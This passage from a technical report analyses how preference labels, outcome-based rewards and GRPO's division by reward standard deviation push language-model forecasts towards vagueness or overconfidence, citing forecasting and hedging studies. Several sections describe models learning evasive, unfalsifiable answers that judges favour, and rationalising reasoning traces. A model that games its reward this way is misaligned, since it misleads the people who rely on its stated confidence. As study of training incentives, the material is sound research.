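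*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way, since it found that reward models and model judges favour vague text more than people do. The researchers used a language model to make answers vaguer while trying to keep everything else the same, then compared the choices of the reward models and judges with the majority vote of three people. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs testing vagueness. The model judges, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers far more than people did.

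Models can favor vague answers and still mark down hedged ones, because an answer can be vague without expressing doubt. Bharadwaj and colleagues use "vagueness" to mean making many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. Their example of a specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version, which is also unhedged, is that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that such claims may have drawn fewer penalties in the training data because they are hard to prove wrong.

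A customs model could respond to both pressures by writing that good paperwork supports timely clearance and that most delays are manageable. A judge would find no hedge to mark down, and the answer makes no forecast that could be proved wrong on Friday. But it is useless to the importer, who needs to know whether to make a backup plan. Counting hedges alone would miss this kind of evasion.

### When a hedge deserves a low mark

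A hedge helps the reader only if it is more common on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it writes "I may be wrong" on all of them, the reader can only give every answer the same 70% chance of being right. Now suppose it hedges on only 40 answers, and 20 of those are right, along with 50 of the 60 unhedged ones. The reader can then give the hedged answers a 50% chance and the unhedged ones 83%, which improves the average Brier score from 0.21 to 0.18. Raters who mark down hedges penalize wasted words in the first case but useful information in the second.

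Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how much the placement of hedges matters. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI model chooses one and places it on a board that the person can't see. The experimenters showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked whether they would accept each move or step in. Everyone saw the same moves, only about 36% of which were right, but the messages that came with the moves varied.

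| Message from the AI | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 78% | 79% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| With the description, plus hedges only on wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| With the description, plus hedges where the model was most uncertain | 50% | 60% |

With the original wording, people accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. A precise description helped considerably because people could compare it with their request, much as a reader can check the reasons in answer A. Hedges, which the experimenters put on about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones, helped further. For the hedged wrong moves, acceptance fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedge added. Acceptance of correct moves went from 79% to 74%. That difference was not statistically significant, but with about 42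 people per version, a small loss could have gone undetected.

No real model could hedge like that, because the experimenters used the right answers to decide where the hedges went. Poelitz and colleagues therefore also tested hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty, which they measured by asking it to spread its belief over the available pieces. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, barely more than the 64% or so expected from hedging at random. The hedges lowered acceptance of the 13 correct moves from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the 29 wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant.

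People can learn how far to trust a model's hedges if they get feedback. In a quiz game run by Zhou and colleagues, an AI agent worded its correct answers confidently and hedged its wrong ones, and players found out after each round whether relying on it had been right. After about 20 rounds, they relied on nearly all the confident answers and almost none of the hedged ones. In another version, the agent gave five confident wrong answers early on. Players then made the right choice only 86% of the time in the later rounds, when the agent's wording was reliable again. Players who instead saw five needlessly hedged correct answers recovered to 98%.

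How informative a hedge is depends on how the model hedges across many answers, but a labeller sees only two answers to one prompt and gets no feedback about the rest. Nobody can tell from a single "I'm not sure" whether the model writes it every time or only when it has reason to.

Some instructions for model judges try to separate good hedges from bad ones. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a method for generating preference data, includes a five-level honesty scale. "Confidently incorrect" is at the bottom, and "correct but uncertain" is one level below the top. The top level covers answers that are correct and confident, as well as answers with small mistakes that say exactly where they might be wrong. The scale also treats an answer with no hedge as confident, as readers do. It works well for questions with known answers, where a model that is right has little reason to sound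 doubtful. But if a judge used it to grade a forecast after the event, an answer saying that a shipment would "certainly" clear customs would get the top level if the shipment cleared and the bottom level if customs held it.

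## What a reward model learns when the outcome picks the winner

Suppose a developer waits until Friday and labels whichever answer came closer to what happened as the better one. Simple arithmetic shows that this rule favours an overconfident answer over an honest one, even though it looks objective. Some developers already train forecasting models with it. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), for instance, describes ranking a 5% forecast above a 10% forecast when the event didn't happen, then tuning a model on the ranked pairs.

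### From a 70% chance to near certainty

The arithmetic requires a number for answer B. Let B put the chance of clearing at 95%, while answer A still gives 70%, which is the true chance. If the shipment clears, 95% is closer and B wins the label. If customs holds it, A wins. B therefore wins 70% of labels, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns that win rate into a reward gap of

ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

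in B's favour. Yet B is the worse forecast. Its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725, against 0.21 for A.

Tuning then magnifies the gap. With β at 0.1, ideal tuning multiplies the odds of B over A by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. A model that at first wrote the two answers equally often would then write A, the honest one, about once in 4,800 times. The factor drops to about 58 when the true chance is 60%. For unlikely events, the labels favor estimates that are too low. If a shipment has only a 30% chance of clearing, "5%" beats "30%" in 70% of labels.

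A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, since this one reproduces the labels perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a 51% majority among raters is enough to make the ideal tuned model give only the majority's answer. They propose a different penalty that makes the tuned model give each answer in proportion to the reward model's preference. That would stop tuning from magnifying the majority's preference, but the customs model would still write "95%" in 70% of cases, because the labels favour it.

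The calculation assumes balanced pairs, with the same two answers compared whether or not the shipment clears. If the developer labelled only the shipments that had cleared by Friday, every label would favour B. The calculation also assumes independent events. If a port strike held up a whole week's shipments, nearly all of that week's labels would favour A. Similarly, a thousand labels about one election reflect only one independent outcome.

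The last assumption is that the reward model isn't given the outcome. It gets only the prompt and the answer. It may learn from them that the evidence favours clearance, but it can't learn which shipments customs will hold. It therefore has to give each answer a single score, whether the shipment clears or is held.

### How the size of a win gets lost

Judging each pair by Brier score doesn't fix this, because every label stays the same. B scores better when the shipment clears (0.0025 to A's 0.09, where lower is better), and A scores better when customs holds it (0.49 to B's 0.9025). Any other proper scoring rule would give the same winners, because the forecast that gave a higher chance to what happened always scores better.

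A scores higher overall because its wins are larger. Over 100 shipments, B beats A by 0.0875 on each of the 70 that clear, a total of 6.1 points, while A beats B by 0.4125 on each of the other 30, a total of 12.4 points. But if each shipment yields one preference label, B leads 70 to 30.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses the general problem. The researchers call anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as Friday's result, "hidden context". They prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted reward model ranks answers by their average win rate. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot asks students whether they want to see information about a grant for low-income families. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer other content, so the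 chatbot learns to leave out the grant information, which matters enormously to the minority.

The same theorem also covers a choice among more than two forecasts. Suppose the model gives five different forecasts for shipments with a 70% chance of clearing, and the forecast closer to the outcome wins each comparison.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Average win rate against the other four |
|---|---|---|
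| 50% | 0.25 | 30% |
| 60% | 0.22 | 40% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 70% |

The honest forecast has the best Brier score but ranks third of five. The 90% forecast ranks first, although it is exactly as inaccurate as the 50% forecast, which ranks last. Forecasts of 95% and 99% would rank higher still.

No set of Bradley–Terry scores can match all these labels exactly. The higher of any two forecasts wins 70% of the time, so the model would need the same gap of 0.85 between 70% and 80%, between 80% and 90%, and between 70% and 90%, even though the first two gaps must add up to the third. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases the fitted scores match the choice frequencies as closely as the formula allows. Here the fit scores 90% about 0.70 points above 70%, enough for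 ideal tuning to multiply the odds of the overconfident forecast by about 1,100.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover which answer is better on average, even with unlimited comparisons. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that choices reveal the difference in quality only relative to the noise in people's judgments. A 70% win rate could come from a small difference that raters see clearly or a large one that they see poorly.

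Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a similar impossibility result and recommend collecting different data. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, they asked labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The labellers reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. For forecasts with known results, the difference in Brier scores already gives the size of each win, so labellers don't need to estimate it. A reward model fitted to those differences by least squares would learn that A is better by 0.0625 on average.

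### What forecasting contests have already shown

People who run forecasting contests know this problem well. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) studied forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, so someone whose private beliefs are well calibrated can look overconfident.

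*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters competing for a prize. One believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of the prize. If she reports anything above 90% while the other stays honest, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her estimated chance to 80%.

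Contestants do behave this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, told the organizers that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games. He then looked for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest, in which the reports and results fully determine the winner, can always make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. A forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, but such a contest has only finitely many ways to turn results into winners. Some different reports must therefore give the same chance of winning, and a forecaster whose honest report is one of these loses nothing by submitting another. The result covers the rule "the closer answer wins", which is a deterministic contest with two entrants and one event.

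Scoring contestants over many events reduces the role of luck. If a label compared two models' total Brier scores over ten independent shipments, the model that always said 95% would win only if nine or ten of them cleared. The model that always said 70% would win 85% of the time. But *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that, contrary to common belief, honesty isn't always the best policy even over many events. A forecaster who is far ahead can do better by moving her reports towards her rivals' to protect the lead. The paper also shows that two forecasters will be roughly truthful if they are evenly matched and sufficiently unsure of each other's reports. Even then, the developer can't tell from a label based on ten events which answers deserved the credit.

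### A lottery instead of a winner

Witkowski and colleagues get around their own theorem by drawing lots. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, which then rises or falls according to how her score compares with the average of the others. With two forecasters, the chance that A wins is

1/2 + (S_A − S_B)/2

where S is 1 minus the Brier score. Since A's chance rises in a straight line with her own score, she does best by maximizing her expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting what she believes.

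They designed the lottery to solve a problem in awarding prizes to people. Using it to produce preference labels is this report's own derivation, and no published test of it has been found. After the result is known, the developer computes the two scores and draws the label at random with the resulting probability.

| | A's score | B's score | Chance that A gets the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment clears | 0.91 | 0.9975 | 45.6% |
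| Customs holds it | 0.51 | 0.0975 | 70.6% |

Across both outcomes, A wins 0.7 × 45.6% + 0.3 × 70.6% = 53% of the labels. B still wins more often when the shipment clears, but its edge is much smaller than A's when it doesn't. The fitted reward gap is now 0.125 in favour of A, the honest answer. Ideal tuning with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of that answer by 3.5, which turns an even split into 78% honest answers.

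The method also works with more than two forecasts, because it makes average win rates follow average Brier scores. In the five-way example, the 70% forecast now has the highest win rate, 51.3%. The 60% and 80% forecasts each win 50.6% of the time, and the 50% and 90% forecasts each win 48.8%.

These margins are tiny, so the lottery needs many labels. The honest answer, "70%", needs about 1,000 comparisons with "95%", or about 40,000 with "80%", before its lead reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. Under mild conditions, Witkowski and colleagues prove that no other truthful contest with two forecasters and one event picks the more accurate forecaster more often.

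The developer can remove much of the randomness by skipping the draw and training on the probabilities. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes training on such "soft" labels, which might give one answer a 70% chance of being better. With labels of 45.6% and 70.6% in place of wins and losses, about 55 comparisons between "70%" and "95%" would be enough.

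Making the lottery more decisive would be a mistake. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), which also recommends lottery prizes, warns that the incentive to exaggerate returns if the payout rewards beating the crowd too heavily. The same happens in the customs example if A's chance of winning follows the Bradley–Terry curve, with the difference in scores multiplied by a large enough factor. A wins about 53% of the labels with a factor of 2, as before, but the two answers are almost exactly even with a factor of 10, and A wins only 40% with a factor of 20.

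### When only some labels follow the outcome

Human raters don't follow the result every time. Suppose a share w of labels goes to the answer closer to the outcome, while the other labels come from raters who judge the reasoning and pick the overconfident answer only 20% of the time. B's overall win rate is then

0.7w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.5w

which passes 50% once w exceeds 0.6. Tuning turns that threshold into a tipping point. With β at 0.1 and an even start, ideal tuning would have the model write B 27% of the time if w is 0.55, and 73% of the time if w is 0.65. At w = 0.3 it would almost never write B.

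This threshold depends heavily on the other raters. Here outcome bias would have to decide most labels before it did serious harm, but if the other raters pick the overconfident answer 40% of the time, w needs to exceed only one third. If they already prefer it slightly, as the annotators in Zhou and colleagues' data preferred plain text to hedged text, there is no threshold, and outcome bias only adds to B's existing majority.

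Random mistakes, by contrast, shrink A's lead but can't put B ahead unless they affect more than half the labels. If raters prefer A 80% of the time but accidentally click the wrong button in 30% of cases, A's win rate falls to 62%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) similarly distinguishes independent errors around a stable preference, which average out as the data grows, from errors that keep pushing in the same direction, which don't. The paper proposes a hypothesis about how stress might affect raters and a plan for testing it, but the statistical point doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis is right.

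Experiments confirm that reward models can tolerate a good deal of random noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the trend predicted by theory still held after noise flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels, although the fit was slightly looser. The theory implies that noisy data needs more comparisons before the trend appears.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two small reward models on a public preference dataset after swapping some of the labels. Randomly swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap in one model, while the other required 33%. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell much more slowly and reached chance only when half the labels were swapped. Swapping the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps almost eliminated the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

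That finding matters for outcome bias because raters are more likely to lean on the outcome when two answers seem equally good. Wu's swaps were milder than outcome bias in one respect, since they didn't consistently favour one kind of answer. Labels that follow the outcome do favour one kind whenever the more likely result occurs. A developer who tested the reward model on more labels like these would see nothing wrong, because the model would predict them well.

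### A bonus for sounding sure

Raters can also favour B on Monday because it sounds more confident, and the arithmetic of that bias is gentler. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the Brier score, plus a bonus of λq, where q is the stated probability and λ is the strength of the raters' taste for confidence. If the true chance is p, the expected reward equals a constant minus (q − p)² plus λq. It is highest at

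q = p + λ/2

up to a maximum of 100%. With λ at 0.2, the best report for a 70% shipment is 80%, and the expected Brier score worsens by only 0.01. It takes a λ of 0.6 to push the best report to 100%.

The bonus adds the same ten points to a 60% chance as to a 70% chance, so a reader who knew about it could subtract them. Lichtendahl and Winkler similarly observe that a decision maker who allows for the exaggeration in contests can still end up well calibrated. The correction fails near the top of the scale, where true chances of 90% and 97% both become 100%. It fails much more widely when the closer answer wins, because every chance above 50% moves towards 100% and the importer can no longer tell a shipment with a 60% chance from one with a 90% chance.

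This calculation depends on the Brier reward, which favors stated probabilities close to the true ones. Ordinary preference labels provide no such incentive unless raters add it by checking the reasoning. Using a scoring rule as the training reward is one way to provide it.

### Luck in actions and luck in probabilities

Outcomes can still make good labels. Suppose two answers recommend different ports, and the developer tries each recommendation on a separate shipment. Shipments through the first port clear on time 60% of the time, and those through the second 50%. The first port wins a comparison if its shipment clears on time and the other doesn't, which happens in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases. The second wins in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and the rest are ties. The better port therefore wins 60% of the comparisons that aren't ties.

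Luck can put the worse port ahead in a small sample, but this becomes less likely as the data grows. After 20 decided comparisons, the worse port is ahead about 13% of the time, and the better port's lead reaches two standard errors after about 100. The Bradley–Terry model fits these labels exactly, with each port's score equal to the logarithm of its odds of success, so given enough data the reward model ranks any number of ports correctly.

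For stated probabilities, more data reinforces the mistake. The honest 70% forecast has a 30% chance of leading the bolder one after one label, 8% after 11, and less than one in 10,000 after 101. Comparing two ports is different because each has its own shipments, and the importer wants to know how often those shipments clear. The two forecasts describe the same shipment, so the bolder one wins whenever the likelier result occurs, however badly it overstates the chance. Outcome labels correctly teach a model to say "yes" instead of "no" about a 70% shipment, since "yes" wins 70% of the time, but they teach it the wrong level of confidence.

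Outcome-based labels can also favor the worse action when wins differ in size. Suppose a backup truck costs $100, and a delay without one costs $1,000. Going without the truck is $100 cheaper on the 70 shipments in 100 that aren't delayed, so it wins 70% of labels. But it costs an average of $300 per shipment, three times as much as always booking the truck. If labels recorded the difference in dollars, the truck's average advantage would reach two standard errors after about 20 shipments.

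## Forecasting models trained on resolved events

Several teams have trained language models to forecast without human raters. They ask the model for probabilities about events that have since resolved, hide everything published after the forecast date, and reward the model based only on what happened. A confident tone doesn't affect the reward, so these experiments isolate the effect of the outcome.

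### Preferring the closer forecast

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* uses nearly the same labelling rule as Friday's in the customs example. The researchers collected 12,100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, such as whether Sam Altman would attend the presidential inauguration, and set aside the 2,300 that resolved last for testing. For each of the others, a 14-billion-parameter model read news from 14 days before the question resolved, reasoned about it in writing and gave a probability. The researchers asked again, up to four times, until they got a different probability. This left 9,427 questions with two reasoning traces each. The trace whose forecast was closer to the outcome became the preferred answer, and the researchers trained the model on these pairs using DPO with β = 0.1.

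They did this with Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They also trained a control version of each model on the same pairs, but picked the preferred trace at random, to check whether the models were learning something just from the news in the traces.

| Model and labels | Mean Brier score | Forecasts scoring under 0.05 | Forecasts scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, untrained | 0.221 | 21.0% | 7.26% |
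| Phi-4, random labels | 0.214 | 20.4% | 6.43% |
| Phi-4, outcome labels | 0.200 | 35.7% | 8.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, untrained | 0.212 | 23.2% | 7.48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, random labels | 0.212 | 23.1% | 7.61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, outcome labels | 0.197 | 32.8% | 8.52% |

Both models improved to about the accuracy of the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 0.196. Phi-4 made a third of its gain even when trained on random labels. The researchers suggest that Phi-4 learned more from the news because its own knowledge ended earlier. The other two thirds of its gain, 0.014 points, must come from the outcomes.

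Labels that record only which of two forecasts was closer to the outcome should push forecasts towards 0% and 100%, and the table shows that they did. A score under 0.05 means the forecast was within about 22 points of the outcome, and a score above 0.5 means it missed by more than about 71. Every forecast below 22% or above 78% therefore falls into one of the two right-hand columns. At most 28% of Phi-4's forecasts were that extreme before training, and at least 36% were afterwards. The researchers suggest that the Brier score's squared penalty naturally limits overconfidence, but these labels leave that penalty out.

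Yet average accuracy improved, which would not have happened if the forecasts had collapsed into false certainty. One likely reason is that the untrained models were underconfident. Suppose that events a model rates at 70% actually happen 90% of the time. Its average Brier score on them is 0.13. Forecasting 90% would lower this to 0.09, but even an overconfident forecast of 99% would lower it to 0.098. An underconfident model can therefore improve by making more extreme forecasts, even if they become overconfident. Underconfidence is plausible here because the news came from only two weeks before each question resolved, when many of the answers were probably fairly clear.

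The labels also help show which direction the evidence pointed. If one trace ends at 30% and the other at 80%, the outcome will usually be closer to the forecast based on the better reading of the evidence.

The size of the changes fits this explanation. The share of Phi-4's forecasts with very good scores rose by 14.7 percentage points, about nine times the 1.6-point rise in the share with very bad scores. Moving forecasts from 50% to 90% improves the average Brier score if more than 70% of the moves are in the right direction.

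These results don't show whether the new extreme forecasts were too extreme, because the researchers reported no calibration error. A model that gives 95% when it should give 85% could produce all the figures in the table. Training also stopped after four or five passes through the data, when accuracy levelled off, so the forecasts may have remained well short of the near-certainty that ideal tuning would produce.

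### Paying each forecast its own score

Three months later, an overlapping team dropped the comparison between two traces and rewarded each forecast with its own Brier score, made negative so that higher is better (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*). The reward therefore depended on the size of each miss. They trained the same small version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions, and then on a larger set with about 100,000 computer-generated questions added.

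In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the logarithmic score instead. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a program had generated from news articles. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked up the outcomes without seeing the forecasts, so its mistakes could add noise to the rewards but couldn't favour forecasts for how they sounded.

| Model and training | Test questions | Brier score, before and after | ECE, before and after |
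|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, ReMax, combining seven forecasts | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215, 0.190 | 0.089, 0.062 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, modified GRPO | The same 1,265 | 0.215, 0.192 | 0.089, 0.054 |
| Qwen3-32B, mean-only GRPO | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247, 0.179 | 0.218, 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B, mean-only GRPO | 500 generated from news | 0.243, 0.198 | 0.173, 0.060 |

Calibration improved in every row. On questions people wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus, Qwen3-32B's Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved. The model had a lot of room to improve, since answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. But taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model made its calibration slightly worse, so the gain didn't come from smoothing out random variation. On the Polymarket questions, the market's prices had a Brier score of 0.151 and were still far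 more accurate than any of the models.

Models can also learn from outcomes that are still unknown when they make their forecasts. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models search the web each evening, forecast events due to resolve the next day, and receive rewards once the outcomes are known, so they can't find the answers in their training data or search results. Three open models improved in accuracy and calibration over successive rounds of this training.

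A model can learn good calibration from single yes-or-no outcomes, but not every training run went well. When Turtel and colleagues used standard GRPO without extra safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron, the model wrote that the chance was "extremely low, almost zero" and then answered 0.000. In another case it wrote that the probability was 1 "unless I'm missing something". With a modified GRPO, only 7.9% of forecasts were in those ranges.

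*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites this drift as a general danger of training on outcomes for long enough. Turtel and colleagues report it more narrowly, as something they saw when they scaled up to 100,000 questions while keeping a particular step of GRPO and training the model on each question only once. The reward was a proper scoring rule throughout, so the problem was how the algorithm used it.

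### How GRPO can undo a proper score

To compare the answers in a group, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In a group of two forecasts, the rewards are equally far above and below their average, so this division always produces advantages of +1 and −1. As in the contest, the closer forecast is reinforced by the same amount whether it won by a little or a lot.

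Larger groups keep some information about size, but not enough. Suppose the model writes four forecasts for a shipment that has a 70% chance of clearing, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The last two columns give the advantage averaged over many such shipments.

| Forecast | Reward if it clears | Reward if customs holds it | Average advantage without the division | Average advantage with the division |
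|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.36 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Without the division, the honest forecast gets the strongest push. With it, the strongest push goes to 90%, and training slightly discourages the honest answer. The calculation for the 90% forecast shows why. When the shipment clears, its reward is 0.065 above the group's average, and when customs holds it, the reward is 0.235 below. The average advantage is

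0.7 × 0.065 − 0.3 × 0.235 = −0.025

The four rewards are close together when the shipment clears, with a standard deviation of 0.057, and far apart when it doesn't, at 0.168. Dividing by these figures enlarges the small gain much more than the large loss:

0.7 × 0.065/0.057 − 0.3 × 0.235/0.168 = +0.38

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, identified this mechanism for yes-or-no events. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. They show that in large groups the division makes the model learn as if outcome k had the probability

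q̃(k) = [q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)] / Σⱼ [q(j) / (σ(j) + ε)]

Here q(k) is the true probability of outcome k given what the model has read, σ(k) is the standard deviation of the rewards when outcome k happens, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the group above, the formula gives 87% for clearance, so the model would learn as if 87 shipments in 100 cleared, when only 70 do.

The distortion also compounds. If all the forecasts in a group are close to the same value, the formula reduces to one rule for both the Brier and the logarithmic score: the model learns odds roughly equal to the true odds multiplied by the odds it already states. A model that correctly says about 70% states odds of 2.33 to 1. Multiplying these by the true odds, also 2.33 to 1, gives 5.4 to 1, or 84%. Once its forecasts gather around 84%, the target moves to 93%, and then to 97%. Under this rule, a forecast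 short of certainty is stable only if the true chance is exactly 50%.

Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern in a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. The model could output any whole percentage from 1 to 99. When trained with standard GRPO and a logarithmic score as the reward, it output 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

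They then trained Qwen3-4B on real biology experiments, asking it how likely suppressing a given gene was to strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO, which has no such division, reached 0.038. Accuracy at picking the likelier answer was 67% or 68% in each case, so a developer could not have detected the problem from accuracy alone.

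Ye and colleagues confirmed the damage in a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searched a news archive before each forecast. They trained it on Polymarket events with and without the division. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2. Before this training, the model scored 0.731 on the test questions. After 39 steps of training with Brier rewards, it scored 0.673 without the division and 0.763 with it, the latter worse than before training.

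Some of that difference came from broken outputs, which received the worst possible score. The version with the division produced 121 in 3,188 forecasts, while the other produced 3. But a significant gap remained when both versions gave a valid answer, mostly because of poor calibration. Training with the logarithmic score gave a similar result, with few broken outputs in either version. Accuracy at picking the most likely outcome again didn't differ significantly.

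The remedy is to subtract the group's average and leave out the division. Ye and colleagues prove that, with G answers in a group, subtracting the average only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G and leaves its direction unchanged. *Future-as-Label* used this version, and so did Turtel and colleagues in their modified GRPO. However, the division also keeps unusually large rewards from destabilizing training. Without it, Turtel and colleagues' model sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or wrote gibberish. They added penalties for both, and for answers with no explanation, which made these failures rarer. With the penalties, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges.

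With more than two outcomes, the division can cause overconfidence, but it can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another, depending on which outcomes produce the most varied rewards. The proofs assume that every answer in a group draws on the same evidence, which isn't true of models that run their own searches, but the experimental results are consistent with the theory.

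### Whether models learn to argue for the result

Poor reasoning can still produce a well-calibrated forecast. These methods reward the whole reasoning trace as well as the final forecast. If the shipment clears, a 95% forecast reached by dismissing the port's backlog for no good reason scores better than a 70% forecast reached by weighing the backlog properly. Training then makes both the careless argument and its conclusion more likely.

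In a position paper, Lee and colleagues argue that the reward in forecasting is unusually simple, in that a model can earn more by moving its forecast towards 0% or 100% whether or not its evidence supports such confidence. A model that has learned this shortcut has less to gain from searching and reasoning well. They propose also rewarding the quality of the reasoning, as judged by another model, but they don't test how often training on outcomes produces bad arguments.

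Under a proper scoring rule, the careful trace still scores better over many independent shipments. Luck matters more when similar events are rare, as with presidential elections, and when dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalty for large misses.

Training on the same questions more than once is riskier still. On the first pass, the model writes its reasoning before any reward has revealed the answer, so it can't tailor the argument to the result. On later passes, it may have learned the answer from earlier rewards and can write reasoning that leads there. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once because repetition caused severe overfitting, in which the model in effect "learns the future".

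Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much the luck in a single outcome harms training. Levy took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage probability. Levy rewarded one version of a small Qwen model for getting close to the true answer. A second version was rewarded for getting close to a random result drawn from that probability, so a problem whose answer was 40 had a 40% chance of being scored against 100 and a 60% chance of being scored against 0. A third version was rewarded only for using the right format.

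After 512 problems, the model trained on true answers was right about 75% of the time, and the one rewarded only for format about 67.5%. The model trained on random results averaged 65%, so its feedback was no better than none. Levy also tried training on real outcomes from forecasting sites, and those models ended up answering 50% to every question. Training on Polymarket's current prices instead of outcomes worked much better.

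These results probably exaggerate the harm from luck. Levy used GRPO with the division, which pushes a correct forecast of 40 towards 0 even when the model has plenty of data. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted this choice and said it weakened the outcome-based results. The models in *Future-as-Label* learned well from outcomes without the division, on about ten times as many questions.

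Market prices still have an advantage over outcomes when data is scarce, because a single outcome is a very noisy estimate of a 70% chance. If the market price for such events is consistently five points off, their average outcome becomes a better estimate only after about 84 events. Lee and colleagues suggest using prices for rare kinds of event and outcomes for common ones. They also warn that a model trained only on prices is unlikely to beat the market.

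Levy's experiments measured the models' answers, not their arguments. No published study seems to have measured whether training on outcomes makes a model's reasoning more likely to rationalize a result. Good calibration can't settle the question. Bereket and Leskovec caution that their well-calibrated forecasts don't necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty in the text before them. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that a coherent reasoning trace may not support its own conclusion, and that this is especially hard to detect in forecasting because nobody knows the right answer when the model writes the trace.

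The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Ye and colleagues on how models use what they read. They saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before and after training, then had several models forecast from them without searching. The articles from the untrained model's searches improved the untrained model's Brier score by 0.099 over forecasting from the question alone, and the trained model's by 0.123. This larger gain is evidence against training having taught the model to pick a confident number and argue for it, since the articles should then have mattered less to its forecasts.

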